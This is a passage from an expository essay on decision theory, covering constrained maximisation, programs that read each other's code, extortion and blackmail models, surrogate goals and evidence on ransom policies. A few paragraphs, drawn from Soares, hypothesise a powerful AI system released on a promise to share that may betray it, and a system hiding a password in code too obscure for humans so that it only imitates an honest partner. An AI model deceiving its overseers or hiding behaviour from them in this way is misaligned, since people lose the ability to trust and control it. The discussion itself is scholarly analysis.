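| 50% | 0.450 | 0.367 |
| 90% | 0.570 | 0.393 |

The order changes when the share passes one in seven, although the dispositions, the game and everyone's skill at reading faces are the same in each row. In the extortion example, a theory's V* was a single number because there was one extortionist with a fixed response rule. Here a disposition's score depends on the population, so we can't say which disposition is better without specifying who else is in it.

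If people copy whichever disposition is doing better, the population may also settle at either extreme. When fewer than one in seven people are constrained maximisers, they do worse and their share shrinks. Above one in seven, they do better, and their advantage grows as others join them. A researcher who surveyed two such populations could correctly rank the dispositions in opposite orders.

Cooperators can influence p and q by how much evidence they ask for before they trust someone, but asking for more lowers both. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. With a lenient standard, p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, and both dispositions average 0.433. With a strict standard, p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, and constrained maximisers average 0.408 while straightforward ones average 0.350. The strict standard puts constrained maximisers ahead, but they do worse than under the lenient one because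 they turn away more of each other. Gauthier's preferred remedy is for people to get better at telling the two dispositions apart. Esmaeili quotes his view that, where constraint seems disadvantageous, the real irrationality lies in failing to develop that ability. Experimenters have tried to measure how good people are at it.

Gauthier also thinks constrained maximisers should refuse poor terms. Someone who will join any arrangement that leaves her even slightly better off than she would be without it is "broadly compliant", and others who know this will offer her as little as they can. If she is known to accept any share of $10, her partners may well demand $9. A "narrowly compliant" person cooperates only on terms that are nearly fair. What others know about a person's policy affects how good her offers are, as well as how many she gets.

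Greene quotes Gauthier's test for a rational disposition: someone who holds it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. Because her disposition affects who will cooperate with her, this test measures the disposition's optimality rather than its stability.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, where a constrained maximiser mistakes a fellow cooperator for a cheat and defects on her. He then argues that even the improved version works only for one person joining a population that follows fixed rules, because she can take r as given. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices, and they are trying to guess what she will do. Franssen concludes that constrained maximisation is then the rational choice only under very demanding assumptions. The table has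 the same limitation. It shows which disposition is better for a newcomer to an established population, but not which one a group will end up with when all its members are choosing.

Straightforward maximisers may cooperate too, if they expect others to notice a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use this in *Translucent Players* to explain why people in experiments cooperate more often than standard game theory predicts. A player who means to cooperate may worry that if he switches to defecting, his partner will sense his guilt and defect as well. An earlier version, *Translucent Players* (2014), gives the partner a probability α of detecting the switch. With the payoffs above and a partner who will cooperate unless she detects a switch, keeping to the plan gives the player 2/3. Switching gives him 1 if she misses it and 1/3 if she detects it, so he should keep to the plan if α is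 above one half. A CDT follower can accept this reasoning, because his switch causes her reaction. He would still defect if she had already moved, which is why the driver leaves him in the desert.

### Programs that read each other

Guesswork matters less when the players are computer programs, since each can receive the other's source code as input. But a new problem arises when each player's choice depends on the other's. If one player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's rule is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both rules are "do the same", two pairs of moves satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which pair is played.

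According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard avoided this by arranging conditional strategies in levels, so that a strategy could respond only to strategies from the level below. He found that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium from the third level up. In one such equilibrium, one player imitates and the other cooperates only with imitators. This leaves open which player takes which role, and why either should expect the other to carry out a visible intention once the other could gain by dropping it. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids the second question by treating a conditional strategy as a program that someone designs in advance and that then runs as written. The designer tries to write a program that does well against the programs it is likely to meet, including copies of itself.

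Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea a general form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and a player who submits anything else gets at best the payoff for mutual defection, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved that the same method can support any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

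Tennenholtz's program responds to another program's code, not its behaviour. It defects against a differently written program even if that program is certain to cooperate. If a blank line is added to one copy, the original defects against it, although the copy still makes the same move as before against any third program. Two groups of cooperators who wrote their programs separately would defect against each other every time. The problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because payoffs depend on how a player arrives at her move as well as on the move itself.

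*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then the statement itself is provable. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true. One can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable and both searches succeed. The argument works even if the two programs have different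 texts.

Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true things, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will. It comes much closer to rewarding behaviour than Tennenholtz's program does, but it rewards only cooperation that it can prove, so it is fair only to agents whose behaviour is simple enough to prove things about. For example, a program might cooperate with everyone unless arithmetic contains a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, this program always cooperates. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a FairBot reasoning within that system finds no proof that the program will cooperate, and defects. It would have cooperated with a simpler program that cooperates unconditionally, although the two programs make the same move in every match.

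Searching for proofs can take a very long time. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs with limited time, so bounded versions of FairBot can cooperate too. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces proofs with simulation. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. If ε is 5%, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy that move.

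Against Oesterheld's program, an opponent who cooperates with probability x meets cooperation with probability ε + (1−ε)x. With the payoffs used above, she averages

1/3 + 2ε/3 + x(1 − 2ε)/3.

This rises with x as long as ε is below one half. With ε at 5%, someone who always defects gets 0.367 and someone who always cooperates gets 0.667. How she arrives at x makes no difference, so the problem is fair. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, extends the method to more than two players. It also shows that simulation can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can if the programs share a source of random numbers, but that without one it can't support all of them. Treating programs that act alike in the same way therefore rules out some agreements that a comparison of texts would support.

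### The stone marked "cooperate"

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could defect against them and get 1 instead of 2/3. Gauthier's constrained maximiser does the same. Danielson wrote one program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators and another that exploits them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two programs do equally well against themselves, each other and unconditional defectors. The exploiting program does better against unconditional cooperators, so it seems the better design.

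In an example from Soares, an FDT follower plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a stone with the word "cooperate" written on it. Nothing about the stone depends on her choice, so she defects and gets 1. Now suppose 10% of her opponents are stones, and the other 90% cooperate only with people who would cooperate with both them and stones. If she defects against stones, she gets 1 from each stone and 1/3 from each of the others, an average of 0.4. If she cooperates with everyone, she gets 2/3 every time, so FDT recommends cooperating even with stones.

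With these payoffs, a policy of exploiting stones gains her 1/3 each time she meets a stone and loses her 1/3 each time she meets someone who objects. She should therefore exploit stones if they outnumber the people who object. People who don't care how she treats stones don't affect the comparison. Danielson's exploiting program came out ahead in a field that contained unconditional cooperators but nobody who objected to exploiting them. The sparing program comes out ahead when the field includes enough opponents who do object.

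Soares adds that we should weight opponents by what they have to offer. If a match against a stone has ten times the stakes of any other match, exploiting stones is the better policy even when they are only 10% of opponents. He guesses that the objectors have too few resources to protect the stones in the real world. He gives reasons but no measurements, and the guess could easily be wrong in a small community where everyone hears how everyone else behaves.

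The objectors also complicate the definition of a fair problem. They respond only to behaviour, so their response is theory-extensional in Greene's terms. But Yudkowsky and Soares count only what an agent does in the problem at hand, and the objectors judge her by what she would do in a different one. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, does this too. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. This lets it cooperate with FairBot and exploit the stone. If we exclude all such responders as unfair, we exclude most of what people mean by a reputation, since a lender who asks how a borrower treated her last lender is also judging her by her conduct in another problem.

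### Mimicry

The obvious objection to Gauthier is that the best disposition is to look like a cooperator and defect. Esmaeili describes Gauthier's first reply, which is to assume that people are transparent and so rule out deception, and points out that this makes the argument hard to apply to real decisions. In the translucent case, the formula already allows for deception through q, so we can calculate how often a mimic must succeed to do better than a constrained maximiser. In the middle row of the table, constrained maximisers average 0.45. A mimic who deceives a cooperator with probability m averages 1/3 + m/3. He does better than they do when m is above 0.35, which means he can fail nearly two times in three and still come out ahead.

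He can't expect to keep that advantage if others copy him. If every straightforward maximiser learns to deceive at that rate, q rises from 0.1 to 0.35 and p/q falls to about 2.3, below the constrained maximisers' threshold of 3. Constrained maximisers then have to become stricter or give up cooperating. Either way, mimics have fewer people to exploit, so mimicry is self-limiting. This doesn't restore Gauthier's conclusion, because the cooperators lose as well.

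Another reply is that the traveller may be unable to mimic honesty. If her face gives her away, she can't choose to look honest and then keep the fare. Her realistic options may be to look like someone who won't pay or to become someone who will, perhaps by dwelling on how grateful she will be when she reaches town. Becoming willing to pay is clearly better, but this argument supports honesty only for poor liars.

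An FDT follower, like a CDT follower, will keep the fare if the driver's prediction doesn't depend on her decision. This happens if he goes by looks alone and her honest face would look the same even if she meant to cheat him. FDT recommends paying a driver who can tell whether this particular passenger will pay, but it gives her no reason to pay one who only knows that most people with her sort of face do.

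Soares makes this point about people who hope to bargain with a powerful AI system. They might release it on the understanding that it will leave them half of everything. If they think there is a 50% chance that it keeps its word, they expect a quarter of everything on average, and they consider that a good return. But if a treacherous system would have looked the same to them, they would have released that one too, and it would have kept everything. Their decision depends on what such systems tend to look like, not on what this one will do, so the system gains nothing by keeping its word. To give it a reason to do so, they would have to understand it well enough to release it only if it would share.

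A reader who can run or inspect a program is better placed to predict it than someone judging a person by their face. A program can't carry out a plan to cooperate in Oesterheld's simulation and defect in the real match if both give it exactly the same input, because it can't tell them apart. But this works only if the reader can follow or reproduce everything in the program. Soares imagines a system with a password hidden among parts too obscure for people to understand. The system cooperates with anyone able to find the password, which a more capable reader does. People don't find it, so the same code and policy that make the system an honest partner to the more capable reader make it only imitate one to them. A cautious reader can refuse to deal with any program it doesn't fully understand, but it would also turn away honest programs that are merely complicated. Such refusals would put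 programs with hidden parts at a disadvantage, and Soares says he doesn't know how much obscurity would still be worthwhile.

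## Extortionists who choose whom to threaten

The extortionist in the earlier example threatened known payers in 90% of years and known refusers in 2%. Those rates were assumptions, but we can derive rates like them from what she gains or loses by sending a threat. In a forum comment, Nicolas Macé treats a problem with a perfect predictor as a game for two players, in which the agent moves first and the predictor sees the move and makes her best reply. An extortionist who forecasts well is in nearly the same position. She writes only to people she expects to profit from, so her incentives determine the response rule. A correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) guesses that game theorists would get the right answers about predictors if somebody specified the problems in enough detail. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky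 and Soares developed FDT.)

### When a threat is worth sending

Suppose each payment brings the extortionist $100, and publishing the letters after a refusal costs her $50 because it exposes her too. As before, her target loses $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing. Assume she always publishes after a refusal. She could save $50 by not publishing, but if people expected that, nobody would pay her. Before she writes to a neighbour, she predicts whether he will pay, and her prediction is correct for 95% of payers and 95% of refusers.

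If she thinks a target will pay with probability x, she expects a threat to earn her 100x − 50(1 − x), which is positive when x is above one third. How confident she can be depends on her prediction and on how common payers are. Let r be the share of payers in the town. Threatening the people she expects to pay is profitable if

0.95r × 100 > 0.05(1 − r) × 50,

which holds when r is above 2.6%. Threatening the people she expects to refuse is profitable if

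0.05r × 100 > 0.95(1 − r) × 50,

which holds only when r is above 90.5%. When 95% of the town pays, for example, half of the people she takes for refusers are payers she has misread, so she may as well write to all of them.

| Share of payers | Who gets threats | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.6% | Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| 2.6% to 90.5% | Predicted payers | $95 | $50 |
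| Above 90.5% | Everyone | $100 | $1,000 |

Refusing works better than paying in the middle row and much worse in the bottom row. A lone refuser among payers gets a threat every year, because the extortionist has learned to distrust her predictions of refusal. If people copy whichever policy does better, a town that starts in the bottom row will end up with no refusers. In a town that starts in the middle row, payers become rarer until they fall below 2.6% and the threats stop. The few remaining payers then do as well as everyone else, because their neighbours' refusals protect them. If payers become more common again, the threats resume.

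FDT's advice therefore depends on how many people follow it. Suppose everyone in town who doesn't follow FDT pays. A single FDT follower should pay too, because she will get a threat whatever her policy is. But if a tenth of the town follows FDT and these followers all reach their decisions in the same way, refusing together brings the share of payers down to 90%. The extortionist then stops threatening predicted refusers, and each FDT follower loses $50 a year on average instead of $100. Scoring FDT in this town therefore requires knowing what share of the population follows it, as well as the response rule.

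The middle row also depends on how well the extortionist predicts. If she is right with probability a, payers lose 100a and refusers lose 1,000(1 − a), so refusing is better when

a > 1,000/1,100,

or about 91%. At 80% accuracy in an evenly divided town, she still threatens only predicted payers, but payers lose $80 a year and refusers lose $200.

She can be this careless because a refusal costs her much less than it costs her target. In the Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, a refused threat costs each side $1,000,000 and the demand is $1,000. The blackmailer therefore profits on average only if she is more than 99.9% sure that her target will pay. Refusing is the better policy if her predictions are more than 99.9% accurate. The two thresholds match because both sides lose the same amount when a threat is refused. In a population with equal numbers of payers and refusers, her confidence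 that a predicted payer will pay equals her accuracy, so refusers do better than payers whenever she has reason to send threats.

The number of refusers it takes to keep the extortionist from threatening everyone also depends on how much a refused threat costs her. If a refusal cost her $10 instead of $50, she would threaten everyone if at least about 66% of the town paid. If it cost her nothing, she would threaten everyone if anyone paid. Anything that makes refused threats more expensive for her, such as a more active police force, protects people who refuse.

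### Letters about termites

Refusing can also pay off when the person demanding money is unable to do any harm. Levinstein and Soares describe such a case, XOR Blackmail, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter from him. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and would not pay. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

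An EDT follower who receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000, while refusing would be evidence that she has lost $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because neither the payment nor the decision procedure behind it affects the termites.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor never errs. Payers get the letter whenever they have no termites, which is 99% of the time. Refusers get it only when they do have termites, which is 1% of the time. Payers lose

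0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

on average, and refusers lose $10,000. Both groups have termites equally often, and the $990 difference is what payers send to the predictor. Levinstein and Soares's own formula would put the payers' loss at $11,000, because it charges them for the letter even when they have termites and therefore don't receive one. The correction doesn't affect the ranking.

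The predictor writes only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. A researcher who surveyed only people who had received letters would therefore compare lucky payers, who each lost $1,000, with unlucky refusers, who each lost $1,000,000. She might wrongly conclude that paying is a thousand times better. A fixed distribution was misleading in the town, but it would not mislead her here, because for any given mix of sound and infested houses, refusing saves the owner $1,000 in each house.

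Before any letter arrives, even an EDT follower prefers the policy of refusing to pay, and she would spend up to $990 to bind herself to it. If she hasn't bound herself, she pays once she has the letter.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a version with higher stakes. An AI system that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real uses the same rule to decide whether to send a letter demanding $100 million. A system that pays loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

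### Predictions from stolen source code

A CDT follower refuses in XOR Blackmail but pays when the threat is real. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher obtains a trading system's source code and can use it to predict the system's behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, he can't stop it, and only a payment of $100 million within a day will keep it from activating. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay, so a system that would refuse never faces the threat. A system that follows CDT would pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

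If the researcher cared only about his average profit, he would need to be more than 60% sure of payment to make a threat worthwhile, since he stands to gain 100 and lose 150. If his predictions were imperfect, refusing would be the better policy as long as they were more than 60% accurate. Refusing requires much less accuracy here than in the town because the demand is two thirds of the threatened loss instead of a tenth.

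A defender of CDT can reply that a CDT follower who knows that somebody is about to steal its code would first rewrite itself to refuse, so the thief would find the new version. Soares and Fallenstein agree that CDT recommends this, and that a CDT follower would even pay for the opportunity. But they add a second version, Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher bases his prediction on the system's original code. The system can rewrite itself after he has taken the code and before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

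| What the researcher predicts from the original code | The system binds itself to refuse | The system does not bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| It will bind itself, so he releases no virus | 0 | 0 |
| It will not bind itself, so he releases the virus | −150 | −100 |

According to CDT, the system's choice has no effect on which row it is in, because the researcher is working from an old copy. Binding itself gains nothing in the top row and loses $50 million in the bottom one, so a system that follows CDT doesn't bind itself. The researcher traces the same reasoning in the original code, releases the virus and collects $100 million. A system that follows FDT expects the copy to decide as it does, so it compares the top left entry with the bottom right one and binds itself.

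Soares and Fallenstein point out that the CDT follower might pay to prevent the improvement. If it were certain that its copy would not bind itself, it would give up $49 million to keep the new rule from being installed, because it would expect to lose $149 million in total by paying and $150 million with the new rule.

Rewriting itself sooner would not have helped the system, because the researcher bases his prediction on the original code, and no later rewriting can causally affect that prediction. When a CDT follower rewrites itself, it adopts a rule that does well in problems that start after the rewriting and leaves its behaviour in older ones unchanged. Anyone who has kept the original code can create a problem of the older kind. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts refuses in the ordinary case but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the copy's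 behaviour as independent of its own. UDT refuses in both cases because it also takes into account that the same algorithm produces its own decision and the copy's.

We therefore cannot credit CDT with the policy its followers would eventually adopt without asking when the responders made their predictions. Step 1 of the calculation has to include how a theory's followers would modify themselves as part of their behaviour, and the response rule in step 3 has to specify which version of them the responder has studied.

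### After the threat has arrived

A refuser in the middle row of the town's table still gets a threat in one year out of twenty. When she does, she knows that paying will cost her $100 and refusing will cost her $1,000. MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, holds that any plausible decision theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs. This principle says that if an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each option will bring her, she should take the option that brings her the most. The refuser violates it, and so does somebody who takes the box with the visible bomb in MacAskill's case Bomb. In Bomb, the predictor is long dead and the agent is the last person in the universe, so she can't defend her choice by its effect on how others treat her later. To the objection that nobody is ever completely certain, MacAskill answers that a similar principle would cover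 people who are nearly certain.

Breaking the rule costs the refuser an extra $900 in 5% of years, or $45 a year on average. But she also avoids threats in another 90% of years, which would have cost her an average of $90 a year as a payer, so she comes out $45 a year ahead. MacAskill can accept all of this, since on his view a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act. He declines to call this "rational irrationality", because it is the disposition that is rational and the act that is irrational.

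Schwarz gives a starker example, in which a victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will never face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim would probably have escaped blackmail if she were known to refuse, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

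The example is persuasive largely because the blackmailer demands only $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when he wrongly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. Above that error rate, FDT also recommends paying, so the two sides disagree only about a blackmailer who almost never makes a mistake. People's intuitions about such a blackmailer may be weak evidence.

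The dispute resumed in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. In one of the post's examples, everybody is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates each sleeper and wakes only those she predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later for no benefit. FDT tells people who have woken up to cut off the leg, because being disposed to do so made them likely to wake. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they are already awake, so the amputation can't make waking any more likely. Similarly, if a predictor blackmails only people who would pay him $100, it is better to be disposed to refuse, but somebody he has already blackmailed should pay. On this view, a decision theory is about which choices are rational, while someone designing an AI system may reasonably want to know which dispositions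 are beneficial.

A reply the following month turned Bomb into a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the criminal has also wasted work and attracted police attention. He therefore attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. Paying is like taking the Right box for $100, and refusing after an attack is like taking the Left box with the bomb in it. The reply adds only the harm that a refusal does to the criminal. This gives him the same reason as the extortionist to leave refusers alone, whereas Bomb's predictor had no reason for her behaviour.

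The ransomware version makes the policy of refusing easier to understand. A company that never pays ransoms accepts an occasional disaster in exchange for fewer attacks. But the example doesn't settle what the company should do once its files are encrypted. Bentham's Bulldog could approve of the policy and still think that a manager who sticks to it after an attack acts irrationally.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied is willing to give up the claim that refusing blackmail is "rational". Most people agree that anyone who could commit in advance to refusing blackmail should do so. Schmied suggests making a single general commitment now, to act in every situation as one would have wanted to commit to acting. Someone who refuses to pay is then keeping that commitment, whether or not the refusal is rational. In a later series of posts, *Decision theory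 and metaphysics*, he argues that the full view behind FDT and UDT does depend on metaphysical claims, and that these claims are true.

Commitment theory works well against an extortionist who studies her targets after they have made the commitment, but it has more trouble with Retro Blackmail. A CDT follower who makes the general commitment because of its causal effects has no reason to extend it to people who are predicting her from an earlier version of herself. This hardly matters for humans, because nobody has an accurate enough record of their earlier minds, but it could matter for a program whose original code somebody has kept.

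MacAskill's separation of acts from dispositions also has a practical weakness. The extortionist responds to what her target will do. If he is disposed to refuse but believes that paying is the rational act once the letter comes, he may talk himself into paying. If she predicts well, she will foresee this and treat him as a payer. She will treat him as a refuser only if his disposition is strong enough that he would refuse even while believing he ought to pay.

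Schwarz suggests getting round this by changing what the agent cares about. He imagines Donald, whom Stormy is considering blackmailing over an indiscretion. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than give in, CDT tells him to refuse. In the town, a CDT follower would refuse if his pride in doing so were worth more than $900 to him, which is how much more he loses if the letters are published than if he pays. The extortionist then has as much reason to avoid a proud CDT follower as an FDT follower. To predict how she will treat somebody, we therefore need to know his preferences as well as his decision theory. Schwarz thinks a CDT follower who cares about what happens to others would do well in a world like ours.

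### What the prediction is based on

In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT gives a passenger no reason to pay a driver who judges by looks alone. MacAskill points out that predictors often use such crude evidence. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by asking where people come from. An extortionist could similarly rely on the fact that people from one part of town usually pay. A resident would get the same threats whatever her policy, so FDT tells her to pay.

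Bentham's Bulldog objects that the method of prediction shouldn't matter if two methods always give the same answer. Suppose one predictor looks for a gene that nearly always goes with taking both boxes, while another simulates the agent and makes mistakes in exactly the same cases. FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second, even though anyone who knows one prediction also knows the other.

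Two methods of predicting who will pay can give the same results for everyone as they are, but different results for someone if she changed her policy. If a payer became a refuser, an accurate simulation would predict her refusal, but her genes and address would stay the same. To compute induced distributions, we need to know which threats she would get under each policy. If the two methods would still give the same results after any change of policy, the gene would have to change along with the policy, and FDT would treat the methods alike.

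Elsewhere in the post, Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT gives no answer unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure. The extortionist has only watched her neighbours for years, and it is unclear whether her guess would count as even an approximate copy of a neighbour's reasoning. Once we know each person's policy, we can calculate V* without settling this, because we need only the rates at which she would threaten payers and refusers. But we would have to settle it in step 1 to find out whether an FDT follower pays.

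### Extortionists who threaten everyone

Some extortionists may make threats without predicting who will pay, out of malice or carelessness or because they lose little when someone refuses. Suppose that a share k of the extortionists in the middle row threatens everybody, while the rest predict with 95% accuracy and threaten only predicted payers. If each person comes to the attention of one extortionist a year, payers lose an average of 100(0.95 + 0.05k) a year and refusers lose 1,000(0.05 + 0.95k). Refusing is better only if k is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

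A refuser who could tell selective extortionists from indiscriminate ones would pay only the indiscriminate ones, because refusing does not deter them. But this gives a selective extortionist a reason to pose as an indiscriminate one. She might even become one if she expects people to notice and give in. Each side then has a reason to commit before the other does.

A proud man refuses indiscriminate extortionists as readily as selective ones, and loses $1,000 each time he refuses an indiscriminate one. A UDT follower can consider what share of extortionists are indiscriminate when she chooses her policy. If she believes the share is 10% and can't tell which kind she is dealing with, she pays every extortionist who threatens her.

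### Threats and hard bargains

Refusing every demand of the form "pay me or you will be worse off" would rule out much ordinary business. Suppose a pipe has burst in Ruth's house. A plumber offers to repair it for $100, and the damage will cost her $1,000 if he doesn't. Her options have the same payoffs as if she had received the extortionist's letter. But if everybody knew that she never pays, the extortionist would usually leave her alone and she would lose nothing, while the plumber wouldn't offer the repair and she would lose $1,000.

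If Ruth couldn't tell extortionists from plumbers, she would have to apply one policy to both. In the middle row, refusing extortionists saves her an average of $45 a year compared with paying them, but refusing a plumber costs her an extra $900 each time. Refusing everyone is therefore the worse policy if pipes burst in more than 5% of years.

One test is whether the other party would still carry out the harm with no hope of payment. The extortionist wouldn't, since publishing the letters costs her $50. The plumber doesn't cause the leak, and he would go home if Ruth had no money. The test gives the right answer in both cases, but many real negotiations fall between them. Suppose a seller would part with a table for $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100. The seller demands $90 and says she will keep the table otherwise. If she does keep it, she gives up the $20 she could have gained by selling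 at $80. She makes the demand only because she thinks he will give in, so it partly resembles extortion, although she has every right to keep her table.

The buyer could adopt a policy of refusing any price above $80, the price that splits the gain equally. If the seller can predict this, she will offer him $80 instead of $90. This is Gauthier's narrow compliance, which protects people from poor offers just as refusing protects them from threats. But the two may disagree about what is fair. If he insists on paying no more than $75 and she insists on at least $85, they will make no deal and lose the $40 they could have shared.

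CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT don't define the baseline from which a threat departs. An FDT follower can decide without classifying the demand, by asking how the other party would behave if the follower's policy were different. The answer is obvious for the plumber and the extortionist. For the table, it depends on how stubborn the seller is and how well she can predict the buyer. A buyer who overestimates how well she can predict him will refuse deals he should have taken.

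### Surrogate goals

Even a successful policy of refusing leaves people exposed to the extortionist's mistakes. Tobias Baumann's proposal of surrogate goals is meant to make those mistakes less harmful. An agent adopts a new goal in the hope that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of something the agent originally cared about.

Suppose everyone in town owns a worthless painting and responds to a threat to burn it as they would to a threat to publish their letters. Payers would pay $100 to save the painting, and refusers would let it burn. If burning a painting costs the extortionist $49, $1 less than publishing the letters, she will threaten to burn the paintings instead. In the middle row, payers still lose $95 a year on average, but refusers now lose nothing instead of $50.

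Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied a general form of this idea, which they call safe Pareto improvements. In their setting, people delegate the playing of a game to representatives, such as computer programs. The people change the representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original ones. To show this, Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that the representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way, but they don't need to predict how the representatives will play.

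The arrangement depends on how much it costs the extortionist to burn a painting. If burning were free, she would have no reason to spare predicted refusers. She would threaten everyone's painting, and payers would lose $100 a year instead of $95. Even at $49, she starts making threats at a very slightly lower share of payers than before, so a town just below the old threshold could begin to receive them. The arrangement may therefore make payers worse off in a few towns, though it leaves everyone at least as well off in most.

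People must also treat the painting as seriously as the letters, which is the harder requirement. A payer who receives a threat to his painting can save $100 by refusing, without losing anything he originally cared about. If payers start refusing, the extortionist will notice that threats to paintings no longer bring in money and go back to threatening to publish letters. A surrogate goal therefore stops protecting people who refuse if it leads anyone to refuse more often.

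## Evidence on how people respond to known policies

To rank real policies, we would need to measure how often people with each policy receive threats, which few researchers have tried to do. Kidnapping provides some field evidence, because some governments announce that they will not pay ransoms while others have a reputation for paying.

### Ransom policies and kidnapping

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. That month, the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail, and within hours the kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian. The policy binds only the U.S. government, so families and companies can still pay, and other governments have often made concessions to free American hostages.

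In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) finds little evidence that the U.S. policy of refusing concessions deters kidnappers. A terrorism database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016, compared with 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. Britain also refuses concessions, while France and Germany have a reputation for paying. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages since 2001, counts 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It reports no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens among the hostages.

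These counts leave out how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach, so they don't measure risk. If twice as many Americans as French people lived and worked in dangerous places, New America's figures would mean an American's risk was about a fifth lower than a French person's. Jenkins mentions the large number of Americans abroad as one possible reason they top the list.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reach the opposite conclusion by following groups of countries over time. The groups include the United States and Britain together, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay. They use a statistical model that looks for dates when the rate of kidnapping changed. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001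 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. According to Jenkins, they credit the American and British policy with preventing an 87% rise in the median rate of kidnappings of those countries' citizens. Neither government switched to paying openly, so nobody could observe that rise, and the figure depends on the model being right about what would have happened.

The policies that kidnappers met in practice also differed less than the official ones. According to figures quoted by Jenkins, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of American cases, 10.4% of British cases and 23.8% of cases from the ten paying countries between 2001 and 2013. Before 2001, the American share was 23.1%, higher than the paying countries' 20.2%, so a kidnapper who judged by results in those years had no reason to avoid Americans. The earlier American share may include concessions by other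 governments, as well as the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, made in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon.

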